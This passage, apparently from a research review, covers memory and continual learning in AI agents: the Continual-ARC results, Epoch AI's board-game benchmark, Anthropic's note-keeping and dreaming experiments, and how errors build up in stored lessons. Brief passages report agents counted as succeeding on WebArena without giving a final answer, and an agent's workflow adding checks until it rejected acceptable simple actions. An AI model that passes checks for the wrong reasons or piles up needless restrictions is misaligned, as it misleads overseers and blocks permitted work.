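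Let U be the average percentage of the budget that the learner uses over the stream, and U₀ the percentage that its reset version uses. A perfect memory would pay what the reset learner pays the first time each rule appears, and nothing after that. Call its average U*. The share learned is then

L = (U₀ − U)/(U₀ − U*)

Suppose the reset learner uses 40 per cent of its budget on every puzzle. A learner with perfect memory would use that much on only 25 of the 200 puzzles and nothing on the rest, so U* is 5 per cent and the most memory could save is 35 points. A learner that uses 26 per cent on average has saved 14 of those points, so L is 0.4. A learner that keeps nothing from earlier puzzles scores 0, and one whose notes make it worse scores below 0.

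After the stream, the experimenters freeze the learner and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The first test has four new inputs for each of the 25 rules and measures memorisation. The second has 100 puzzles with unseen rules and measures generalisation. On both tests, the saving is a share of what the reset learner spends:

S = (U₀ − U)/U₀

A learner that uses 20 per cent of the budget where its reset version uses 40 has an S of 0.5.

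### Replaying demonstrations and taking notes

In the simplest learner with a memory, ordinary code stores every demonstration the learner buys and shows them to the model again for free when the same rule returns. A "program library" also asks the model for a Python program, stores the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it on the next puzzle with that rule.

The main agent uses prime-agent, a publicly available harness in which the model can write notes after seeing the final verdict. Lenton and colleagues ran it as shipped and again with "expert guidance", instructions to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. They also trained the weights of Qwen3.5-9B to imitate a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash. GLM was given the expert guidance and showed what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached.

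| Learner | Share learned on the stream | Saving on known rules | Saving on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, harness as shipped | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GLM, stored demonstrations | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| GLM, harness with expert guidance | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM, program library | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, stored demonstrations | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, program library | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
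| Qwen, trained weights | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

With the harness as shipped, which let the agent write whatever notes it liked, GLM's share learned was 0.12 (95 per cent interval −0.16 to 0.36), so the agent may have learned nothing. Code that stored and replayed every demonstration it had obtained had a higher share, 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53).

The intervals also reflect only differences between puzzles, not differences between independent runs of the stream, in which an agent might write different notes. For GLM with the harness as shipped, the saving on known rules was 0.12 in the run shown in the table and averaged 0.25 over three runs. That average is clearly above zero but well below the 0.44 from stored demonstrations.

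The notes were often good. GLM had written a rule for every puzzle type, but the harness showed it only six entries at the start of each puzzle, selected without information about which rule the puzzle used. The harness showed the model the right entry on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a stored rule could have helped. Lenton and colleagues also report that some of prime-agent's skills failed to load in their runs, including one for refining its notes. The result for the harness as shipped may therefore understate what it can do.

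With expert guidance, the share learned rose to 0.62, so the model and harness were capable of learning these rules but had lacked a suitable procedure. Because the guidance supplied the procedure that works in this benchmark, 0.62 measures how well the agent can follow a good plan for learning, not how well it can devise one.

The same guidance was not enough for the smaller Qwen model, whose saving on known rules was −0.01 with the harness as shipped and 0.03 with guidance. Lenton and colleagues then had GLM play the whole stream and write the notes for Qwen. GLM left 106 notes and files, but Qwen's saving was only 0.06, within the margin of error. It rose to 0.34 only when both models had the expert guidance. Writing useful notes and using them are separate abilities, and Qwen needed help with both in this test.

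### Three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna

Lenton and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent and two other public harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw. None of the three harnesses saved a measurable amount on either test when used without modification.

None of the three harnesses kept the demonstrations its agent had paid for, so the agents went on buying them. The reasons differed. In prime-agent, an entry survived into later sessions only if the agent saved it as "global". The prompt explained this, but the agent never saved an entry that way. The hermes-agent harness loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained general advice that did not change how much the agent spent. In openclaw, no notes reached the long-term store.

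A stronger request to store anything that might help later raised the saving on known rules to 0.42 in prime-agent. The gains in hermes-agent (0.18) and openclaw (0.07) were within the margin of error. With the full expert guidance, which told the model precisely what to store, the differences between the harnesses nearly disappeared, and all three saved between 0.62 and 0.72.

The agents in these tests had external feedback. They were told whether each answer was correct, and every demonstration was a worked example with the correct output. An agent with neither would have had much less to learn from.

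### Unseen puzzles

Only the trained weights clearly helped with unseen rules. They saved 0.29 (interval 0.23 to 0.35), while notes and stored programs saved little or nothing.

Transfer was possible in principle. The rules in the collection from which the stream comes can all be written with 160 basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling a set of cells, and the unseen puzzles use many of the same operations. An agent that stored those operations separately could have combined them in new ways. However, the program library stored one whole program per rule, and the harnesses stored prose or general advice. Lenton and colleagues therefore attribute the lack of transfer to these particular learners, and their experiment does not show that written memory can't generalise.

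Some of the gain from training came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in prime-agent but 31 in a simple loop without tools, so the harness lowered its score. After training, it solved between 47 and 52, well above 31, so the training must also have improved its puzzle-solving.

Training Qwen on puzzles from two users at once, which doubled the number of different rules to 50, raised the saving on unseen rules to 0.40. With four users and 100 rules the saving was 0.39, so the additional rules brought no further improvement.

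Qwen imitated moves from a stronger model, so these results don't show a model teaching itself. The researchers' first attempts to train without a teacher failed.

### Other streams of tasks

Other benchmarks use tasks closer to paid work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares systems with and without memory on software engineering, signal processing, forecasting epidemics and demand, database queries and strategic games. It runs each system five times per task, sometimes with the items in a different order, because a lucky early item could influence everything the agent stores later.

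The benchmark also varies the kind of memory. One system keeps the entire history in the model's context, one has the model rewrite a notepad at each step, and one extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. The full history serves much the same purpose as the stored demonstrations in Continual-ARC. If a notepad performs no better than the full history, the model's choice of what to write down has added nothing, except perhaps by reducing the number of tokens used.

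Shu and colleagues' AgentCL (2026) controls the order of tasks more closely. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL builds streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test both memory and whether agents can combine what they learned from separate tasks. A random collection can't test combination well, because it may contain no task that needs two earlier lessons at once. Lenton and colleagues point out that AgentCL and Continual Learning Bench both draw on a fixed pool of items, which appear once or return unchanged, so an agent that has only stored an answer can appear to have learned a method.

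*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* proposes a stream in which every task is a small research project. The agent forms ideas about a machine learning problem, runs experiments within a fixed budget and picks a final solution. The benchmark separately measures whether earlier projects improve the agent's starting point, its choice of experiments and its final result. An agent could improve its starting point by copying an old solution without getting better at choosing experiments.

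In a stream of mixed tasks, an agent can also apply a lesson to the wrong task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, tested this with a model that repaired code over 12 rounds, with the same families of tasks recurring. Their harness accepted a new instruction only after it passed tests that run the code. Across 27 randomly ordered streams, average performance was 0.055 higher when the harness retrieved instructions only for the family they came from than when the agent never updated its memory. It was 0.063 higher than when all families shared one memory. Sharing memory was therefore slightly worse than never updating it, even though every instruction had passed the tests.

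### Practising a board game

In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents learn by practicing one difficult task. The agents repeatedly played the first five in-game days of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based exploration game. This segment has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. The agents had the rulebook, a card database and a folder for notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

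GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each played 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started higher. A chart of scores by release date would have shown steady progress without revealing that the agents weren't learning from play.

The agents kept making the tactical mistake of losing too many cards to damage. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way, and a player who moves at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. The agents also explored little before the scored games. Players can choose among 32 broad types of deck, and the best ones may score twice as much as the worst, but most agents used one type in at least half of their practice games.

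A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested that the agents' weak notes were not the whole problem. Epoch AI later wrote a more specific guide with step-by-step instructions, and it had a larger effect. As with expert guidance in Continual-ARC, written advice helped more when agents could act on it more directly.

The July result no longer describes the best models. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports a better measure of learning. This measure compares an agent's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score when it has only two playthroughs and knows that both count. Both scores are the better of two games, so extra chances at a lucky result can't explain the difference.

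In July, models completed no more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and sometimes fewer. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more in one setting, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. Runs of 18 playthroughs added little more, and Epoch AI stopped using them. Practice now helps the strongest agents, but most of the benefit seems to come within the first ten playthroughs.

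GPT-6 Astra's results show why the final score is a poor substitute for this comparison. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that the model reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it bypass much of the travel and damage that make the game difficult. The best of the human players Epoch AI recruited also used the card, so the strategy was legitimate. But the final score doesn't show whether Astra found the trick through practice or saw it in the card database at the outset. Epoch AI has since banned the card.

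A harness setting can affect scores about as much as learning does. When the context gets too long, the harness replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly 3 of the 21 objectives, when compaction happened earlier, at 250,000 tokens. Most leading models gain about that much from practice.

An outside audit of the July version found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in place. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it thinks the benchmark should measure, in part, whether agents can keep good notes unprompted. The benchmark scores are therefore evidence of how models perform with little help, and the same models might do better with a better harness.

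### Newer Claude models and their notes

In November 2026, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* reported more favourable results with the company's own models. An article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), describes the experiments in detail.

One test used the database task from Continual Learning Bench, in which Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. Each question began a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After each attempt, Claude received the correct answer and could write a note. This is the most informative kind of external feedback, because the agent finds out the right answer as well as whether its own was wrong.

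The models used this feedback very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unchecked guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had confirmed. Opus 5 was the first to turn its mistakes into tested rules for later questions and record how it had confirmed each rule.

| Model | Average reward without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 |
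| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary, reproduces Anthropic's figures on memory for three models. All three gained a lot from memory, but the newest models did not gain the most. Opus 5 gained about 0.26 and Opus 5.5 gained 0.18, because Opus 5.5 started higher and reached almost the same score. The older models mainly struggled to use their notes at all.

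Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten. 机器之心 reports that telling Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes and test its explanations nearly doubled its score. For Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, mentioning that the notes folder existed was enough. When Anthropic gave these two models a more specific rule, to record only failures, they lost most of the benefit of memory, perhaps because their notes no longer contained the rules that correct answers had confirmed.

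A second experiment compared the notes models kept while playing the computer game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 had written ten files, counting its main summary, and earned four badges. Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle, item and character, and much of this soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out anything the screen already showed and kept plans, routes and rules it had tested.

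This comparison is weak evidence of how much the notes helped. Fable 5 is a much newer and stronger model, so it would probably have got further with the same notes or with none. To isolate the effect of the notes, Anthropic would need to wipe each model's folder at intervals or give each model the other's notes. The game gave no feedback on whether a note was right, although the badges and the screen showed the agent whether it was making progress.

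### Correcting notes between sessions

Anthropic also sells a feature called dreaming, which *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns and edits the notes. It runs between tasks, when the agent can compare the notes it wrote during a task with the full record of what happened.

In Pokémon Red, Claude had to cross Mt. Moon from west to east. It wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side. After leaving the building, it recorded that it had passed the mountain. It then fell down a one-way slope that led back the way it had come, and concluded that it had walked too far west. With the false note still in its folder, it fell back three times and never reached the next city in that run.

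Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same folder. Claude compared the notes with the session logs, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude walked straight back to the mountain and reached the city, according to 机器之心. No one told Claude that the note was wrong or gave it the right location. The logs already contained the necessary observations, much as replaying the game record exposed false rules in the ARC-AGI-3 experiments. However, this is a single example, and the researchers chose a folder they knew contained an error, so it does not show how often dreaming finds mistakes or replaces a correct note with a wrong one.

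Anthropic tested the process on a larger scale by having Claude Opus 5 build a wiki from about 350,000 company documents. Claude then answered 25 questions about the documents. It met 53 per cent of the scoring criteria with a search tool alone, at most 48 per cent with the wiki alone and 61 per cent with both. Building the wiki took up to 128 sessions, and using it with search saved about 20,000 tokens per question, so building it would save tokens overall only if people asked enough questions.

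The wiki results varied with the task. On 24 questions about company mergers, many of which required facts from several documents, Claude scored 87 per cent with the wiki and 73 per cent with search. The wiki made no clear difference on tasks where a single document usually contained the answer. In another case, Claude turned ten documents into a wiki 1.77 times as long as the originals.

Claude received no correct answers while building these wikis. But it built them from other people's documents, so the experiments test how well it organises information, not how well it learns from its own attempts.

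One legal task did involve feedback. A brief produced with the first wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts about some contracts. Claude then reflected on the failures, proposed new instructions for building the wiki and rebuilt it, and coverage improved. The list of required facts presumably determined what counted as a failure. If so, it influenced the new instructions just as benchmark results influence a harness that engineers revise to raise a score.

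In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) disputes the value of dreaming for strong models. Kumar, who works for the software company Hatchery, reports that agents did best on major memory benchmarks when they searched their own raw logs, and that adding dreaming did not improve the results. Anthropic found an advantage in combining a wiki with search, but its test used documents instead of logs. Both companies have products to promote. Their results are compatible, because a summary helps most when the relevant facts are scattered and a search for one misses the others.

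### How far the results conflict

Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, treats Anthropic's experiments and Continual-ARC as complementary advice about what to store and how to retrieve it. In both, some models failed to make use of their notes until they received better instructions. Expert guidance helped GLM in Continual-ARC, much as a reminder to read its files helped Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's experiments. Large collections of notes did not guarantee success in either.

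The studies disagree on whether an agent can manage its memory without such help. Opus 5 did so on the database task, but GPT-6 Luna could not on the ARC puzzles. Model strength may explain part of the difference. Most runs of Continual-ARC used small or inexpensive models, and Lenton and colleagues expect that more powerful ones might do better. Epoch AI's results support this explanation, since only the models released after July showed measurable learning in the board game.

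The feedback and the harnesses also differed. Claude saw the correct answer after each database question, whereas the ARC learners received only a verdict and had to pay for examples. Lenton and colleagues withheld the correct grid because revealing it would have turned the stream into ordinary supervised learning. Claude could open any file in its folder after seeing the question, while prime-agent chose six entries before it knew which puzzle was coming. Some of the failure in Continual-ARC therefore occurred because the harness did not deliver notes that the model had already written.

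Anthropic's comparison was also easier to pass, because it set an agent with memory against the same agent without memory. GLM's harness as shipped would also pass that comparison, with an average saving of 0.25 on known rules over three runs. It looked weak only next to stored demonstrations, which saved 0.44. The published accounts of the database experiment don't include a similar baseline, in which the harness would show Claude all the earlier questions and their correct answers. Opus 5's notes included answers to earlier questions, so some of its gain may have come from looking them up.

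Testing Anthropic's newest models on Continual-ARC with a plain folder and no expert guidance would narrow the disagreement, as would adding a run to the database task that replays past answers. A good result on the ARC stream would be evidence of generalisation only if it extended to the unseen puzzles, where no written memory has yet produced a clear gain.

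## How errors build up in memory and context

A mistake in an agent's memory can lead to further mistakes, as Claude's false note about Mt. Moon did before Anthropic's offline review corrected it. Within one long task, earlier errors that are still in the model's context can have the same effect. Across tasks, an agent may copy a faulty earlier attempt or rely on a memory entry that is no longer true.

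### Errors that stay in view

If a model has a constant chance p of getting each step of a task right, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. When p is 99 per cent, that chance falls to a half after about 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that p falls as a task goes on, partly because the model's earlier mistakes remain in its context.

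One experiment used a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list that pairs common words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it is given one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

A longer context could cause this decline by itself. To isolate the effect of past errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake was not counted again. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

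Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were no better at handling errors in it. Given an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, yet they too lost accuracy when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models produce likely continuations, and after a run of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

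With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy. Reinforcement learning may have taught the reasoning models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely one. Earlier turns may also have influenced them less because the harness deleted their earlier reasoning from the context. Tsui similarly found that reasoning models have little or no blind spot for errors in their own text.

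Telling the models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results. It helped Gemma3 at first, but accuracy collapsed once the extra text filled the context. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, though this relies on the latest total being all the model needs for the task.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern in annotated failures from more realistic tasks: about 48 per cent of cases on ALFWorld, 33 per cent on WebShop and 20 per cent on GAIA, a test of general assistants. These are rough estimates, because it is often debatable which step was wrong. The result for reasoning models may not carry over to long projects, because an agent fifty steps in has to rely on work that, unlike an addition, it can't redo at every step.

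Hiding past errors from an agent can also do harm when the record shows that they were errors. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that add to their notes with agents that overwrite them. When a website rejected an action, the rejection remained in the overwritten notes in only 26 per cent of cases after two steps, and in under 1 per cent after five. Agents that overwrote their notes repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to them.

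### Wrong examples that agents copy

Many harnesses store earlier attempts and show the agent those from the most similar tasks as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the mistake, and the harness could then store the new attempt as another example.

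The tests used agents based on GPT-4o mini that answered questions about hospital records, predicted a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents got right under different rules for adding more examples.

| What the harness adds | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
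| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that pass a check against the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agent performed worse when it stored every attempt than when it stored nothing new. Using a language model to filter the attempts nearly doubled the score on hospital records, but on driving the agent scored lower than it did with only its starting examples. Only the filter with oracle labels improved scores on all three tasks.

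Another driving experiment shows that the stored mistakes themselves made the agent perform worse. The researchers gave the agent the same retrieved cases but replaced its stored paths with the true ones, and it did better than the uncorrected version. This advantage grew over time when the harness stored everything or used the language model filter, but it shrank and eventually disappeared with the strict filter.

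### A worked example

Suppose an agent without memory fails on 35 per cent of its tasks. If it sees a correct example it fails on 20 per cent, and if it sees a wrong one, on 80 per cent. When a share w of the stored examples is wrong and the agent sees one at random, its failure rate is

e = 0.2(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.2 + 0.6w

The agent's memory contains only correct examples at first, and after every 100 tasks the harness replaces them with the agent's latest attempts. The agent fails on 20 tasks in the first batch, so 20 per cent of its examples are wrong in the second batch, and it fails on 32 tasks. In the third batch it fails on 39, more than it would with no memory. Over further batches, the failure rate approaches 50 per cent.

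With a filter that accepts 90 per cent of right attempts and 40 per cent of wrong ones, the memory takes in 72 right attempts and 8 wrong ones from the first batch, so only 10 per cent of the new examples are wrong. The failure rate levels off at 29 per cent, and the memory stays useful.

A filter that shares the agent's errors does less well. Suppose it also accepts 40 per cent of fresh mistakes, but the examples that misled the agent mislead the filter too, so it accepts 90 per cent of copied mistakes. In each batch, a share 0.2 of attempts are fresh mistakes and 0.6w are copied ones. The filter accepts 80 per cent of all attempts, so the next share of wrong examples is

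w′ = (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6w)/0.8 = 0.1 + 0.675w

This levels off when 31 per cent of the examples are wrong and the agent fails on 38 per cent of its tasks.

| Failure rate, % | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| No filter | 20 | 32 | 39 | 48 | 50 |
| Filter with independent errors | 20 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Filter that shares the agent's errors | 20 | 26 | 30 | 36 | 38 |

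The two filters give the same results for the first two batches because the store has no mistakes to copy yet. A developer who checked the filter only on a clean store would miss the problem. A test with randomly reversed verdicts, like the one on ReasoningBank, would not reveal it either.

### Stores that only grow

Memory can likewise help at first and later do harm over a real stream of tasks. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a series of coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. At intervals they froze its memory and tested it again on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks outside the series.

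With Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank, the agent at first did better than it did without memory. Its score later fell below the no-memory score on both revisited and unseen tasks, and sooner on the unseen ones. Both memory stores kept growing, and after 400 tasks ReasoningBank held 665 entries and Agent Workflow Memory held 270. Hippo, the researchers' own system, held 83. With Hippo, the agent solved 86 per cent of the revisited tasks and 82 per cent of the unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than with either of the other systems.

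Song and colleagues suggest two causes but do not separate their effects. Lessons from attempts that the agent overrated may mislead it repeatedly, as in the worked example. New entries may also displace better ones when the harness selects what to show the agent, in which case a store can get worse even if every lesson in it is sound.

Outdated facts in memory can also cause errors. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), models answered 74 questions from a short list of memories that included the current fact. Replacing one unrelated memory with an outdated version of that fact cut Qwen2.5's score from 74 right answers to 33, and Qwen3's from 74 to 65. In every new mistake, the model gave the outdated fact, although the list still included the current one and the prompt indicated which was newer.

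The published example suggests that this test is harder than ordinary updating. The "current" memory gives Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "outdated" one gives Pierre Beaumarchais, who actually wrote it, so the models' training favoured the outdated answer. But *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found similar confusion in agents that used tools. When the harness retrieved both an old and a new value, some agents picked the old one, asked which to use, or averaged the two. The entries had no dates or sources that could have shown which value to use.

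### Losing earlier skills

An agent can also get worse at old tasks because it has adapted to new ones. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, define this loss for any part of an agent that changes. Let R be the current state of that part, such as its memory or its weights, and Lᵢ(R) the agent's average loss on old task type i, for instance its failure rate. The retained loss is

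L_old(R) = Σ αᵢLᵢ(R)

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. An update from R to R′ has eroded earlier skills if L_old(R′) is greater than L_old(R). With two equally weighted task types, an agent whose failure rates go from 10 and 20 per cent to 18 and 16 has a retained loss of 17 per cent instead of 15, despite improving on one of them.

Agents adapted to new tasks with ordinary updates or with updates that protected what they had relied on for old tasks. The table shows their scores on the old tasks afterwards.

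| What changes | Old tasks | Ordinary updates | Protected updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer service | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Stored skills (GPT-5 nano) | Algebra | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Weights (Llama 3.2 3B) | Anatomy questions | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory (average of two models) | Three kinds of maths | 81.6% | 83.3% |

The workflow result comes from only 68 tasks. The agent solved 27 of them after ordinary updates and 35 after protected ones. After failures on complex tasks, ordinary updates kept adding checks until the workflow rejected acceptable actions on simple tasks. The skill store held at most 30 entries, so new skills pushed out older ones.

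These comparisons show how much loss the protection avoided, but not how much occurred. For memory, Yu and colleagues also report a score of 83.9 per cent before the agent moved on to geometry. The score therefore fell by 2.3 percentage points with ordinary updates and by 0.6 with protected ones. The agent chose what to remember by checking its own answers, and the protection favoured notes that had passed such checks repeatedly. The loss on this measure is much smaller than the decline in the Hippo experiment.

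As knowledge in its weights fades, a model may give false answers rather than decline to answer. *Route to Remember* (2026) tested a method that trains facts into a model's weights. Correct answers fell from 60 per cent on the newest questions to 39 per cent on those with an age of 20 in the benchmark's units. False answers rose from 33 to 50 per cent, while the share of questions the model declined to answer rose by only 4 points.

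### Testing a lesson before storing it

One way to filter out bad lessons is to test whether each would have changed the decision it came from. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Anchor that does this. After finishing an attempt, the agent chooses up to five important steps, marks each as a good or bad decision, and writes a lesson from it. The harness then recreates the situation and measures how likely the model is to take each available action with and without the lesson.

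A lesson has to change these probabilities enough, and in the right direction. If P and P′ are the probabilities before and after, and M is their average, the size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ P′ log₂(P′/M)

with both sums taken over the available actions. It runs from 0 bits, for no change, to 1 bit. A lesson from a good decision must score at least 0.05 bits, raise the probability of that action and make it the model's first choice. A lesson from a bad decision must score at least 0.12 bits and either make the action less likely or put another action first. With two possible actions, a lesson that cuts the chance of a bad one from 60 to 30 per cent scores about 0.07 bits and fails. If it cuts the chance to 20 per cent, it just passes.

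Most of the 2,785 lessons examined barely changed the model's preferences, and some shifted them in the wrong direction. The table shows how Qwen3.5-27B did on 402 new ALFWorld tasks.

| Lessons kept | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those with a large enough effect | 74.9% |
| Those with a large enough effect in the right direction | 96.3% |

Nearly all the benefit of filtering came from checking the direction. The full test kept 41 per cent fewer lessons than the version without a filter.

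Anchor's weak point is that the agent itself marks its decisions as good or bad after seeing the feedback on the attempt. If it marks a good decision as bad, Anchor will select a lesson that steers the agent away from that decision. On ALFWorld, the test also checks only the first token of each action, so it may miss a lesson that sends the agent to the wrong object. The test needs the model's probabilities, which some companies do not make available.

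To get better evidence for its lessons, Hippo has the agent attempt each task eight times. A judge assesses the attempts, and the model compares the good ones with the bad ones before writing a lesson. On WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.2 per cent of tasks without memory. It solved 61.3 per cent when it drew lessons from each attempt separately and kept them all, and 70.1 per cent when it compared attempts first.

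Even when an attempt is correctly labeled a success, the lesson an agent draws from it may be unsound. The judge on WebArena has the true answer and the official result, and it also checks for attempts that succeeded for the wrong reasons. It flagged 412 of 7,937 official successes. In 345 of these, the agent had given no final answer, often on a task where the expected answer was that nothing matched. An agent could learn from such a "success" to stop searching early. When Song and colleagues used only the official verdicts instead of the judge, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points depending on the website, although this also removed the judge's written diagnoses.

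The full version of Hippo reached 72.9 per cent on WebArena, compared with 64.4 per cent for ReasoningBank. Some of this gain came from tasks that closely resemble one another. After the agent learned from a task about adding members to a project, it went from no successes to eight out of eight on each of the next four tasks, which needed the same procedure.

The coding result is more relevant to agents that work without feedback. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge had access to the issue, the record of the attempt and the proposed patch, but not the official verdict or the correct patch. Success per attempt still rose from 81.5 to 88.5 per cent. The agent learned from eight attempts at each issue, and its records included what happened when it ran code, so the lessons were based on more than the model's opinion.

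### Rewriting stored lessons

Merging old lessons into fewer, more general ones keeps an agent's memory small, but each rewrite can introduce errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without memory. The model wrote its lessons from correct solutions, so any harm from the lessons had to come from how it wrote them.

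On 19 such puzzles, accuracy fell from 100 to about 54 per cent when the model updated its lessons after every puzzle. It stayed at 100 per cent when the model wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once. A repeat with ten runs on 33 puzzles showed a smaller drop. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of these puzzles at least once and averaged 58.5 per cent per run. With memory, it solved 55.1 per cent after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5 per cent after ten.

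Stronger agents that managed their own memory also declined. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Measuring the decline from the best score exaggerates it, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. Two models ended 10 points below their scores without memory, one ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead.

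Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to lessons that combine unrelated puzzles, leave out the conditions under which a rule applies, or fit only the few examples the model has seen. Agents that could choose what to store mostly kept the original records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents forced to rewrite them. They performed just as well when the option to rewrite was removed.

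Qwen3.5-27B also did better on AppWorld with the raw records of earlier attempts, scoring 73 per cent compared with 66 per cent without memory. The ACE playbook, which condenses experience, beat the raw records only when the model had the true answers to guide it. With the playbook, the model scored 76 per cent when it had those answers and 65 per cent when it didn't.

Hippo does consolidate its lessons, which seems to conflict with these findings, but it leaves most entries untouched. It compares each new lesson with similar old ones, then adds entries that spell out when the advice applies and deletes the entries they replace. On WebArena, Hippo scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 70.1 for a version that never deleted anything. A version that could also edit and merge entries freely scored 54.6, almost 10 points below an agent with no memory. In the long coding experiment, Hippo beat its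 add-only version by 14 points on revisited tasks and 16 on unseen ones.

### Deleting entries

Deletion works only as well as the signal used to choose what to delete. Xiong and colleagues had the harness remove a stored attempt if the agent had used it several times, mostly with poor results. The table shows scores before and after adding this rule, with the same evaluator deciding what to store and what to delete.

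| Who judged the attempts | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 31.4 → 32.0 | 37.0 → 34.0 | 60.7 → 53.1 |
| A check against the true answer | 38.9 → 42.7 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 63.3 → 67.7 |

The rule always helped when it used true answers, but it did harm in two of the three tasks when it used a language model's verdicts, because the evaluator sometimes removed good examples. Deleting entries that the agent rarely retrieved needs no verdict. Under the strict filter, this cut the hospital store from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering the score, but it can't remove wrong entries that the agent retrieves often.

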